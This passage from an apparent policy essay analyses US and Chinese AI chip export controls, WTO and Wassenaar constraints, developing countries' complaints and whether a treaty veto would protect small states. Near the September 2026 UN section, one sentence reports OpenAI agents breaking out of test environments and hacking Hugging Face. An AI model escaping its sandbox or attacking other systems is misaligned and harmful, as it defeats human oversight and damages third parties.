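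Export controls can reach states that never agreed to them because chipmaking relies on American software and machines. Nvidia's engineers lay out billions of transistors with design software from American companies such as Cadence and Synopsys, then send the layout to TSMC in Taiwan as a data file. TSMC builds the chip in layers, using machines from Applied Materials and Lam Research to deposit and etch the material, and machines from KLA to look for defects. All three suppliers are American, and TSMC has no full set of replacements for their machines.

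US export controls reach foreign-made items through the foreign direct product rule, part of the Export Administration Regulations, which cover sensitive civilian goods. A foreign-made item falls under these regulations, even if it contains no American parts, when it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or when it comes from a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product. For AI chips, the rule adds conditions on the type of chip and its destination. An H100 meets the chip condition because of its performance, and since January 2025 the destination condition has covered the whole world.

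A sale that falls under US law needs a licence only if the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, requires one. It may require one because of the destination, the buyer or the buyer's plans for the chips. Whoever ships the servers then has to apply to the US government, which can refuse or set conditions. Until November 2026, a Malaysian-owned company in Johor needed no licence in practice.

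The bureau's main tool against particular buyers is the Entity List, which names foreign companies and institutions that suppliers may not serve without a licence. In 2020 the bureau wrote a special foreign direct product rule for Huawei, the Chinese technology company, and TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September. In 2023 the bureau listed more Chinese chip designers. Foreign factories now need a US licence before they send chips to such firms, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes a December 2024 rule that brought more foreign-made items under US jurisdiction.

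American police can't arrest anyone in a Taiwanese factory, but foreign firms comply with US export controls mostly because they would otherwise lose their own American supplies. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred US companies from selling to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, after catching it lying about how it had disciplined staff over illegal shipments to Iran and North Korea. Within about three weeks ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. It later paid a $1 billion penalty to get the ban lifted. A manufacturer that depends on American machines, spare parts and software updates would be in a similar position.

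Export controls also put pressure on governments. The bureau's officers visit foreign buyers to check whether goods are where they should be, and they need the host government's permission. Since October 2022, the bureau's policy has been to restrict sales to a company if its government prevents such a visit for 60 days, and then to move the company to the Entity List if the obstruction continues. International law entitles a small state to refuse these visits, but refusing exposes its companies to these restrictions.

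### A ration for most of the world

In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to limit how many AI chips most countries could buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted the world into three tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 close partners. Taiwan was among them (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025).

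The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. Because the bureau had reused a list drawn up for weapons, the tier included China and Russia but also Haiti, Somalia, South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which were not suspected of building frontier models. Every other country was in the middle tier, including India, Brazil and Switzerland.

A middle-tier country had a quota in units of total processing performance, or TPP. To find a chip's TPP, the bureau multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

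989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP.

The quota was 790,000,000 TPP per country, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 chips.

A government could double this limit to about 100,000 chips by making commitments to the United States, chiefly to align its export controls and technology security with American ones. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* reports that a separate exemption for small orders let each recipient import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s.

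For most poor countries the quota would have made no practical difference. Fifty thousand H100s is five times the number in the hydropower state's data centre, and Barbados had no plans for anything that large. The limit mattered to countries with large projects, such as India, Malaysia and the Gulf states. It also made every middle-tier country's supply of a general-purpose technology depend on its foreign ministry's relations with Washington. A government that wanted the second 50,000 had to hand over part of its trade policy, including its policy towards China.

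Companies were to comply with the Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, four months after the rule was issued, the new Trump administration announced that it would rescind it and told officials not to enforce it, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Formal rescission was still only a plan in mid-2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026). The quotas stayed in the regulations for twenty-two months, until the chip rule of 19 November 2026 rescinded them. The official text of that rule confirms that nobody ever enforced the Diffusion Rule.

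Industry protested against the Diffusion Rule, as did American partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster's later analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). None of these governments had a veto, but Washington dropped the quotas. It's hard to credit the foreign governments with much of this, because Nvidia also wanted the rule gone and a new president had just taken office. But the bureau kept the worldwide reach that the Diffusion Rule had given the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

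### The rule of 19 November 2026

The replacement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers there will pass them on. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting one other senior official. Chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the shipments are reported to the bureau.

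Google can equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian company nearby must wait for US government approval to buy the same chips in its own country. Both are subject to Malaysian law and customs inspections. One defence of the difference is that US officials can punish American companies more easily than foreign ones. The difference also gives American companies a commercial advantage over local rivals.

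The rule's other main control applies to data centres everywhere. A licence is necessary if a supplier knows that its chips will go into a centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. In H100s, the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips.

The number is smaller with newer chips, about 330 of Nvidia's B200s. The bureau adds up capacity across data centres that are linked to work as a single system. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks videos for a social media feed.

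This threshold is low by frontier standards. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, 758 H100s would need almost thirteen months to perform 10^25 operations, the training ceiling in the hypothetical treaty. The hydropower state's 10,000 chips come to 158 million TPP, thirteen times the threshold. The data centre's owner would need a US licence to begin renting 759 of them to a Chinese company, even if it had bought the chips years earlier. Morrison Foerster explains that the control continues to apply to a chip after its use changes, whoever then has it. A centre that already served such customers above the threshold has 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence.

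The rule took effect on the day it was published, and the bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Foreign governments can comment like anyone else, and some are negotiating, but they had no formal part in writing the rule. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the US Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting. The official text also puts pressure on governments to police an American rule at home, warning that countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system.

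### How good is the evidence of diversion?

The American justification is that Chinese firms were getting around existing controls. They could not buy the best chips for use at home, so they rented them in other countries or obtained them through intermediaries. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), its chair, John Moolenaar, said China had exploited these loopholes "for years". The bureau says it is concerned about military uses, including better weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

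Diversion happens, but its scale is uncertain. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The range is wide because so little smuggling can be observed directly. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips.

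The new rule immediately followed allegations that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chip shipments to Chinese firms through its regional subsidiaries (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with US inspections. Indonesian officials who raided its local subsidiary at the FBI's request found server racks without their processors, which suggests that nobody had installed the chips there but doesn't show where they went. Malaysia said on 13 November that it was checking with customs whether chips brought into the country had left again.

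Washington may have widened the gap itself. After it stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, some exporters doubted whether the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms still needed licences. Quartz (2026) reported questions about whether such subsidiaries, in Malaysia for example, had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied that the licence requirement had been in place since 2023. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) explains this position in detail. If the bureau is right, part of the problem was poor enforcement of an existing rule.

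The case against the five countries is uneven. Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia each have an ongoing investigation connected with diversion. The bureau never explains why it chose Brazil, according to The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026), which gives as the most likely reason a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese, has been planning a data centre.

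Politics also affected the timing. The Commerce Department was under pressure after reports that it had ignored smuggling, and it issued the rule as President Trump left for a meeting with Xi Jinping, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Ten months earlier, it had eased restrictions on sales to China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips in the class of Nvidia's H200. A licensed sale at least lets Washington know who has the chips and set conditions, but the policy is hard to reconcile with the idea that no advanced chip may reach a Chinese company.

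The November rule is therefore good evidence of how AI powers treat third countries when they compete with each other, but weaker evidence about safety measures. It doesn't limit how large a model anyone may train, so an American company can train one of any size in Johor. A treaty with a training ceiling would also restrict the United States and China, so both would have a reason to keep its burdens low.

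### What the affected governments replied

Stressing Singapore's reputation, two of its ministries said in a joint statement that the country did not condone companies using their association with it to get around other countries' laws, including export controls. The ministries were talking to Washington about "trusted access" for Singaporean companies, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). Ang reports that Thailand's vice minister for commerce said her country was prepared and did not want to become a hub for sending controlled goods on to China. Indonesia, Ang also reports, said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about its likely effects.

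Brazil's government was assessing the rule's impact (Jornal de Brasília, *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips*, 2026). The rule may affect the government's planned purchase of a federal supercomputer and the private data centres it has encouraged with tax incentives, although the rule creates a licence system, not an embargo (Queiroz, *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, 2026). Brazil had already begun to spread its risk by planning in August to spend about 2 billion reais on two AI supercomputers, one American and one Chinese (Jornal de Brasília, *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores*, 2026).

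Malaysia has bargained most openly. On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that he would accept a US condition that American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. He would not accept the same limit on Chinese or other foreign investors, who he said must remain free to produce for their own markets. The summary of the November rule contains no such condition, and Anwar linked the condition to existing agreements, so he seems to have been describing a wider negotiation. He had raised the matter with Trump in person. "We have no other choice", he said, if Malaysia wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)).

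Five days later his position was less settled. He had told two ministers to ask chip manufacturers about the impact, since tens of thousands of workers could be affected, and said talks with Washington were continuing. He had also discussed a joint response with Singapore's prime minister and hoped to do the same with Indonesia's president. He argued that a common position among the members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional association, would strengthen their case (The Straits Times, *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions*, 2026).

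None of the five governments claimed in these replies that the rule violated its sovereignty. They asked for access, promised enforcement or looked for allies, presumably because they expected this to achieve more than a legal protest. But Malaysia's experience suggests that cooperation has limited value. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits to export or transship high-performance American AI chips, and sixteen months later Washington put it on the list.

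How favourably a country is treated depends partly on what it can negotiate. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued a rule that favoured the United Arab Emirates, a rich Gulf state that has made large AI investment deals with the United States. Developing countries' wider complaints about being denied technology long predate AI chips.

### China's version

China has begun to build similar controls. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed to restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would require permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt,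 and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The distinction between deployment and access matters for a small state. A hospital in Nairobi could go on using a restricted Chinese model through an app, but if Kenya's health ministry wanted the model on its own servers to keep patient records in the country, the supplier would need Beijing's permission. The best downloadable models are Chinese, and many countries count on adapting them. The exemptions should protect most of that use for now, but officials can still refuse a simplified licence.

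Beijing has also copied the foreign direct product rule. In October 2025 it announced controls on rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets and some chipmaking equipment. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain products made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the products' value. The controls would have applied to a factory in Malaysia or Germany in much the same way that the American rule applies to TSMC.

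China suspended the measure within weeks. In return, the United States postponed for one year a rule that extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones, as Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) describes. The postponement ran until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025). Third countries were subject to both sets of controls while they applied, and took no part in the talks that suspended them.

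Premise 2 therefore holds well for export controls. Both AI powers write them for their own purposes, and companies in other countries have to obey. The burden falls mainly on countries that build data centres or make electronics, and much less on the poorest. Some of the five listed countries, Thailand most clearly, share the aim of preventing illegal resale, so not all of the burden counts as a wrong.

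### Would a treaty veto have stopped any of this?

If Malaysia had held a veto over every international AI agreement since 2020, the bureau could still have written its Huawei rule, the Diffusion Rule and the November rule, because all three were regulations under American law rather than agreements Malaysia could block. The best evidence for premise 2 therefore comes from measures that the proposed remedy would not have stopped, which is a serious problem for premise 3.

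Malaysia could use its veto to bargain for chips, but only while Washington wants a treaty on AI testing more than it wants the export control. Malaysia could then refuse the treaty until it got its chips. A US administration that rejects global governance of AI would have little reason to agree.

Another answer is to widen the principle, so that a national measure also needs the consent of every state it affects. Malaysia could then veto an American licence requirement, which would in effect give it a right to buy AI chips. But the United States has as much claim as Malaysia to decide its own trade policy, unless it has promised otherwise. It would also be odd to limit the veto to AI chips, since a large economy's decisions about interest rates or grain exports can do more damage to its neighbours.

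A veto could block export controls that are part of a treaty, such as the clause in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues that would have its parties keep AI chips away from countries that don't join. But the United States could still impose the same ban through the bureau, and other chip-producing countries could impose their own. If treaties became harder to conclude, governments that wanted to act quickly would probably rely more on such national controls, as Krisch's findings suggest.

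### Trade law and its security exception

Small states can appeal to one set of existing promises. Under Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, or GATT, members of the World Trade Organization may not restrict exports through quotas or licences, with some exceptions. In 1988 a GATT panel found that Japan had broken this rule on computer chips, partly by taking up to three months to issue export licences. Article I requires members to treat one another's trade equally. A licence requirement for five named countries looks like a breach of both articles.

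Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances. These include trade in goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment, and war or "other emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that each government judges for itself whether the exception applies, and that no panel can therefore review its decision.

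In a 2019 case about Russian limits on Ukrainian transit trade, a WTO panel held that it could decide whether an emergency existed, and that a government must invoke the security exception in Article XXI in good faith. It ruled for Russia because relations between the two countries had plainly broken down. In 2022, other panels rejected the United States' use of the exception to defend its steel and aluminium tariffs because they found no sufficiently grave emergency.

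Under this reasoning Malaysia would have an arguable case, because there is no emergency in its relations with the United States. Washington would answer that its emergency is with China and that the chips could end up with the Chinese military. A panel might well accept this for chips at real risk of diversion. The exemption for American-owned companies would be harder to defend, although Washington could say that they carry less risk.

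Even a victory would probably change little. The United States can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because successive US administrations blocked the appointment of its members. Those appointments require consensus, so the WTO's strongest member could use a veto to protect itself from the court. When China requested consultations over the American chip controls in December 2022, the United States replied that national security was not a suitable subject for WTO dispute settlement.

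A small state that wins a case can also do little to enforce the ruling. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state with fewer than 100,000 people, won a case against American restrictions on online gambling in 2005. Two years later arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by suspending up to $21 million a year in intellectual property obligations, but the United States kept its restrictions.

### The Wassenaar deadlock

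Governments negotiate export controls together through the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996. Its 42 members maintain common lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses, and they can change a list only by consensus. Each member puts the lists into its own law and decides for itself on individual licences.

Western governments say that Russia, a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, blocked many proposed additions to its control lists after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. These governments had wanted to add emerging technologies such as quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment. In September 2024 the United States introduced its own controls on such items and offered easier licensing to countries that adopted equivalent ones. Britain, Japan and several EU members adopted similar controls. In 2025 the European Commission added such items to the EU's common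 control list, citing the blocked proposals.

This sequence supports the opponents of a veto, since one government's refusal removed only the common procedure and left the measures in place. But it explains the controls on AI chips less well. The United States wrote the Huawei rule in 2020, two years before the invasion. Its October 2022 chip controls targeted China, and Wassenaar's founding document rules out directing the arrangement against any state or group of states. The United States would probably have acted alone even if Russia had agreed to everything. The deadlock matters more for future controls that many governments might accept, such as a common list of chips that need tracking.

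Russia could block the Wassenaar lists because it was a member of the arrangement. Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand are not members, but Singapore has copied the lists into its own law for years without having a vote on their contents.

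## What developing countries object to, and what they ask for

Many developing countries resent enforcing control lists on which they had no vote, though Singapore accepts doing so. The resentment dates from the 1970s. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the next year the main exporters of nuclear equipment began meeting in London. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on what they will export and on what conditions. A group of mostly Western governments formed the Australia Group in 1985, after Iraq had made chemical weapons partly from ingredients bought from foreign companies. In 1987 seven rich countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime to slow the spread of rockets that could carry a nuclear warhead.

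None of the three groups is based on a treaty. Members agree on their lists by consensus and apply them through national export controls, and buyers have no say. Critics call the groups supplier cartels. The name is a little unfair, because a commercial cartel restricts sales to raise profits, while these exporters give up sales. But the effect on buyers is similar, since once one member refuses an order, the others usually refuse it too.

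### Promises of peaceful use

Developing countries argue that exporting countries broke a bargain. Under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states have an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and the parties promise to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and materials for it. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons contain similar promises. Countries that gave up these weapons expected technology in return, but the exporters decided among themselves how much to deliver. The exporters answer that the right depends on not building weapons, and that a general promise to cooperate doesn't oblige anyone to sell a particular item to a buyer they distrust. No treaty makes a comparable promise about AI, so developing countries have a weaker legal case there, though a future treaty could include one.

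India has faced these controls more than once. In the 1980s the Pentagon opposed selling it a supercomputer because of India's nuclear programme and ties to the Soviet Union, and the Commerce Department eventually licensed a mid-powered Cray, according to The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders*. India then started a national programme and had its own supercomputer by 1991. When India's space agency arranged to buy cryogenic rocket engines from Russia, along with the technology to build them, the United States invoked the missile regime and in 1992 imposed sanctions on both sides. Russia delivered finished engines but kept the technology, and India didn't fly its own successfully until 2014. Such engines make poor missiles because cryogenic fuel is so slow to load, and many Indians suspected the United States of protecting American launch companies.

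The Non-Aligned Movement, a forum of about 120 mostly developing states that began among countries outside the Cold War blocs, has complained at successive summits that undue restrictions on exports to developing countries persist. Its members want control arrangements to be transparent and open to every state.

In 2021 China took this position to the UN General Assembly. In resolution 76/234, the Assembly urged states to promote cooperation on materials, equipment and technology for peaceful purposes, and not to keep restrictions that conflicted with their treaty obligations. The resolution left existing duties to prevent the spread of weapons in place. It passed by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions, and most Western countries opposed it. At least 42 members of the Non-Aligned Movement therefore didn't vote for it, although the text closely followed the Movement's own language. Some delegates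 may have gone home, since the vote fell on 24 December, but a committee vote some weeks earlier had a similar result.

Some critics of export control regimes also turned out to want to join them more than to abolish them. India, for example, joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2017 and the Australia Group in 2018.

### Four complaints

Developing countries now make four complaints about AI that they earlier made about supplier groups. They say that others write the rules without them, that suppliers deny them technology they need for development, that talk of safety hides commercial interests, and that the rules sort states into permanent classes.

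Exclusion from rule-making is the easiest of these objections to document. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Security Council in September that developing countries can't be reduced to "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", Dunya News reported. She objected to their receiving standards they had little part in creating. The Diffusion Rule had a formal comment period, but Shivam Kumar, an Indian law student, argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026) that foreign governments couldn't use the comment period to contest the rule's basic premises.

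Developing countries have many votes in the General Assembly, but Cai Cuihong and Guan Hang of Fudan University in Shanghai note that its resolutions are only recommendations. Their paper, *The Differentiated Global South* (2026), finds that these countries have the most voice in the forums with the least binding rules and the least voice in those with the most binding rules, such as export control arrangements.

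The complaint about denied technology is based on how much AI might do for poor countries. Dunya News reports that the World Bank thinks AI could bring them a century's worth of development in a decade, while the International Monetary Fund expects it to add only about 4 per cent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over the same period. Both forecasts come with conditions, which for the World Bank are better electricity, connectivity and skills. In many of these countries, chips aren't yet the main shortage. Cai and Guan count about 260 data centres in all of Africa and put internet use at 41 per cent of people in Nigeria and 32 per cent in Rwanda.

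In legal terms, this complaint rests on a right to development. The General Assembly proclaimed that right in a 1986 declaration, by 146 votes to 1 with 8 abstentions. The United States cast the only vote against. Article 1 entitles every person and all peoples to "participate in, contribute to, and enjoy" development, and Article 3 requires states to cooperate in removing obstacles to it. Kumar argues that the right loses its meaning if one government can ration the computing that a modern economy needs.

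But the declaration isn't binding, and it doesn't say which goods a country must be able to buy. It also gives the right to people, and an AI catastrophe would set back their development more than a shortage of chips would. So a government could cite the declaration as easily for a strict safety measure as against one. The word "participate" supports a claim to be heard but not a claim to a veto.

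The Cairo Review applies three philosophers' arguments to chip controls, which give other grounds for the same complaint. Aaron James holds that trade is a shared practice and must give fair gains to everyone who takes part, so controls are unjust if they further disadvantage countries already behind. Laura Valentini holds that coercive economic arrangements must be justifiable to everyone they coerce. Charles Beitz holds that countries that depend on one another must share essential resources fairly, and computing may be becoming such a resource. These arguments could justify guaranteeing chip supplies or requiring the supplier to give reasons for its controls. Further argument would be needed to show that a country short of chips may stop other countries from agreeing to test their own models.

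The usual reply is that controls keep the United States far enough ahead to develop AI carefully, whereas a close race would push its companies to neglect safety. According to *Silicon Borders*, this reply assumes a lead of a few years. On Finke's estimate of about seven months, it is much weaker than it once was, though its defenders can say that the lead would be even shorter without the controls.

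### Is safety a cover?

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, stated the suspicion most fully when he told the Security Council that a safety agenda could become a strategy of technological exclusion if a few set the pace of the frontier while restrictions hold others back. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) also quotes him as saying that decisions on shared risks "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals".

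The November chip rule gives American companies an advantage, which lends him some support. But the officials who wrote the rule defend it by citing the Chinese military, not the danger of losing control of AI, so they can hardly be using AI safety as a cover, though they may be using national security that way.

Dar's warning applies better to a treaty that nobody has signed yet, such as a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. If the treaty left existing applications available, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, companies that had already trained larger models could keep selling them, but no newcomer could train a comparable one. The leading companies would lose their next generation of models but gain protection from later competitors. Drafters could answer Dar by requiring those companies to license their existing models to everyone on equal terms.

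### Permanent classes

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the model for a class system among states. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify, and no others can because the cutoff date is fixed.

Kumar argues that the chip tiers of the Diffusion Rule undermine sovereign equality in a similar way. The tiers closely matched countries' existing alignment with the United States, and a country in the middle tier could not contest its place in any international forum and had no right to an explanation.

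The tiers were worse than the Non-Proliferation Treaty on consent, because non-nuclear states chose to join the treaty and got promises in exchange, including one about disarmament, while nobody asked the middle-tier countries to agree to anything. But the tiers were much less permanent. A middle-tier government could earn a larger quota, and Washington dropped the whole scheme without ever enforcing it. A Secretary of Commerce can also change the November rule's list of countries far more easily than anyone can amend the treaty.

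At a minimum, Kumar wants public criteria for access, a real role for affected states in setting them, and some procedure for review. He admits that this would be another system for sorting states, and that technologically strong states would have the most influence over which criteria counted as principled. He argues that some hierarchies are still better than others. During the Cold War, a Western committee known as CoCom controlled exports to the Soviet bloc, and the countries it affected had no part in it. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, admitted more members and published its lists.

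Wassenaar is a fair example, but its wider membership also made the Russian deadlock possible. If the affected states helped set the criteria for AI chips, someone would have to decide whether one state could block the rest. Kumar's proposal doesn't require such a veto.

### The colonial background

A school of legal scholars called Third World Approaches to International Law, or TWAIL, traces complaints like these to colonial rule. Its best-known work of history is Antony Anghie's *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* (2005). Anghie argues that jurists developed the idea of sovereignty partly to deal with non-European peoples, so inequality was part of it from the start. He is disputing the usual account, in which European states worked out a law for equals and later admitted everyone else.

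He begins with Francisco de Vitoria, a Spanish theologian who lectured on the conquest of the Americas in the 1530s. Vitoria held that the inhabitants had reason and therefore came under the same universal law as Spaniards, which included a right to travel and trade. If the inhabitants resisted Spaniards exercising this right, Spain could lawfully make war on them. Both peoples had the same right, but only the Spaniards had sailed to the other's country and could use it.

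Anghie finds a pattern here that recurs in later centuries. Lawyers describe a gap between civilised and uncivilised peoples, then propose a way to close it, which the powerful administer. The doubled chip quota fits this pattern fairly well, because a country could qualify for it by adopting American technology security standards, and American officials would decide whether it had met them.

TWAIL offers defenders of a veto less support than it first appears to. B. S. Chimni, another leading member of the school, argued in *International Institutions Today* (2004) that bodies such as the World Bank and the World Trade Organization serve a transnational capitalist class that includes the elites of poor countries. In a manifesto two years later, he argued that sovereignty over natural resources should belong to peoples, not states. But only governments could cast a veto over AI rules, and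 sovereign equality would not prevent a government from trading its veto for a data centre that enriches the president's relatives.

The history explains why a diplomat from a former colony may hear "responsible states" and think of "civilised nations". But it can't settle whether a particular rule is unjust today. In 1925, when empires ruled much of Africa and Asia, governments banned the use of chemical weapons in war, and few former colonies would want that ban lifted.

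### What governments asked for in September 2026

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's annual debate in September, compared with those of five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the dangers of increasingly capable AI. In July, OpenAI agents had broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform.

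Jahangir and Hendrix collected statements from governments outside China and the Western AI powers. Excluding Japan and South Korea leaves nine, which the table sorts by what each government asked for: a voice in making rules, access to technology, freedom to regulate AI at home, or a veto.

| Government | What its representative said | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Barbados | Every state should have the opportunity to shape the rules | Voice |
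| Türkiye | The UN should adopt a convention on AI | Voice |
| Pakistan | "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" | Voice, access |
| DR Congo | "The digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide" | Voice, access |
| South Africa | "Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules" | Voice, access |
| Bangladesh | Poor countries need technology transfer, skills and affordable access | Access |
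| India | Each nation has a right "to shape its ecosystem" | Freedom at home |
| Nigeria | "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia" | Freedom at home |
| Argentina | The government is committed "to not regulate preemptively" | Freedom at home |

Five governments asked for a voice, four for access and three for freedom at home. None of them asked for a veto.

Some of these classifications are debatable. Türkiye wanted a common legal framework, which would give it a voice only if it helped to negotiate the text. Nigeria's vice president attacked an attitude to AI more than any proposed rule. South Africa and the Congo tied their requests to their minerals, which may imply a threat to withhold cooperation, although neither stated one. The extracts are also short and record what each government chose to emphasise.

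The acting prime minister of Saint Kitts and Nevis, Geoffrey Hanley, wanted a "meaningful role" for small island states (ZIZ Broadcasting Corporation's *Hanley Urges Voice for Small States in AI Future* (2026)). A Bahamian minister asked for inclusion from the start and warned that access would mean little to countries without the capacity to use the technology, according to The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026). A year earlier, Sibi George of India's foreign ministry told the Security Council that access to technologies for development "must not be restricted" (George (2025), in *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’*).

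Russia, which already has a veto in the Security Council, came closest to asking for one over international AI rules. Its deputy ambassador said that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, and that international dialogue must rest on consensus (Shang and Tan, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, Xinhua).

Defenders of the veto could say that the developing countries didn't ask for one because a request with no chance of success would have lost them goodwill. That may be true of some. Defenders could also say that a protection can be justified even if its beneficiaries never asked for it, as a right to strike may help workers who were too cautious to demand one. This reply is sound, but it means they have to argue for the veto on its merits, without invoking the authority of the governments it is meant to protect.

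Most of what the nine requested can also be provided without a veto. An exemption already gives India, Nigeria and Argentina the freedom they want at home. Having a voice requires a seat and time to prepare. Access to chips is harder because an exemption doesn't supply any. Even so, a written promise of supply would meet that request more directly than the power to block other states' rules.

### The American and Chinese positions

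Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Council that the rapid development of frontier AI was no reason to pause (Shang and Tan). He had gone further in September 2025, saying that the United States would "totally reject" centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies (Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). China called for shared global governance (The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026)). Its ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for solidarity and equal weight for development and security.

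The United States appeals partly to state consent when it refuses to be bound by rules that others write. Developing countries make the same objection to American export controls. Unlike them, the United States can make its refusal effective and also apply its own rules abroad.

The two AI powers had reached a narrow agreement on AI incidents despite their opposition at the UN, according to the Center on International Cooperation. A country that feels excluded from global talks may have more to fear from bilateral talks like theirs.

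China's support for the Global South also serves its own interests. It proposed resolution 76/234 the year after the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC, and looser controls would help Chinese companies more than almost anyone. Those companies sell cloud computing to developing countries, where people also use free Chinese models. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and has for years blocked India's membership, which requires consensus, on the ground that India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 16 October, twenty-three days after Fu spoke to the Council, China proposed its own export controls on AI.

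None of this makes the complaints false. Pakistan can want cheap models and a place in universal forums whatever China's motives are. One test of China's sincerity is whether it will let other countries review its export controls by the standard it asked the Assembly to apply to everybody. The exemptions for open-source technology in its draft count in its favour.

### A divided Global South

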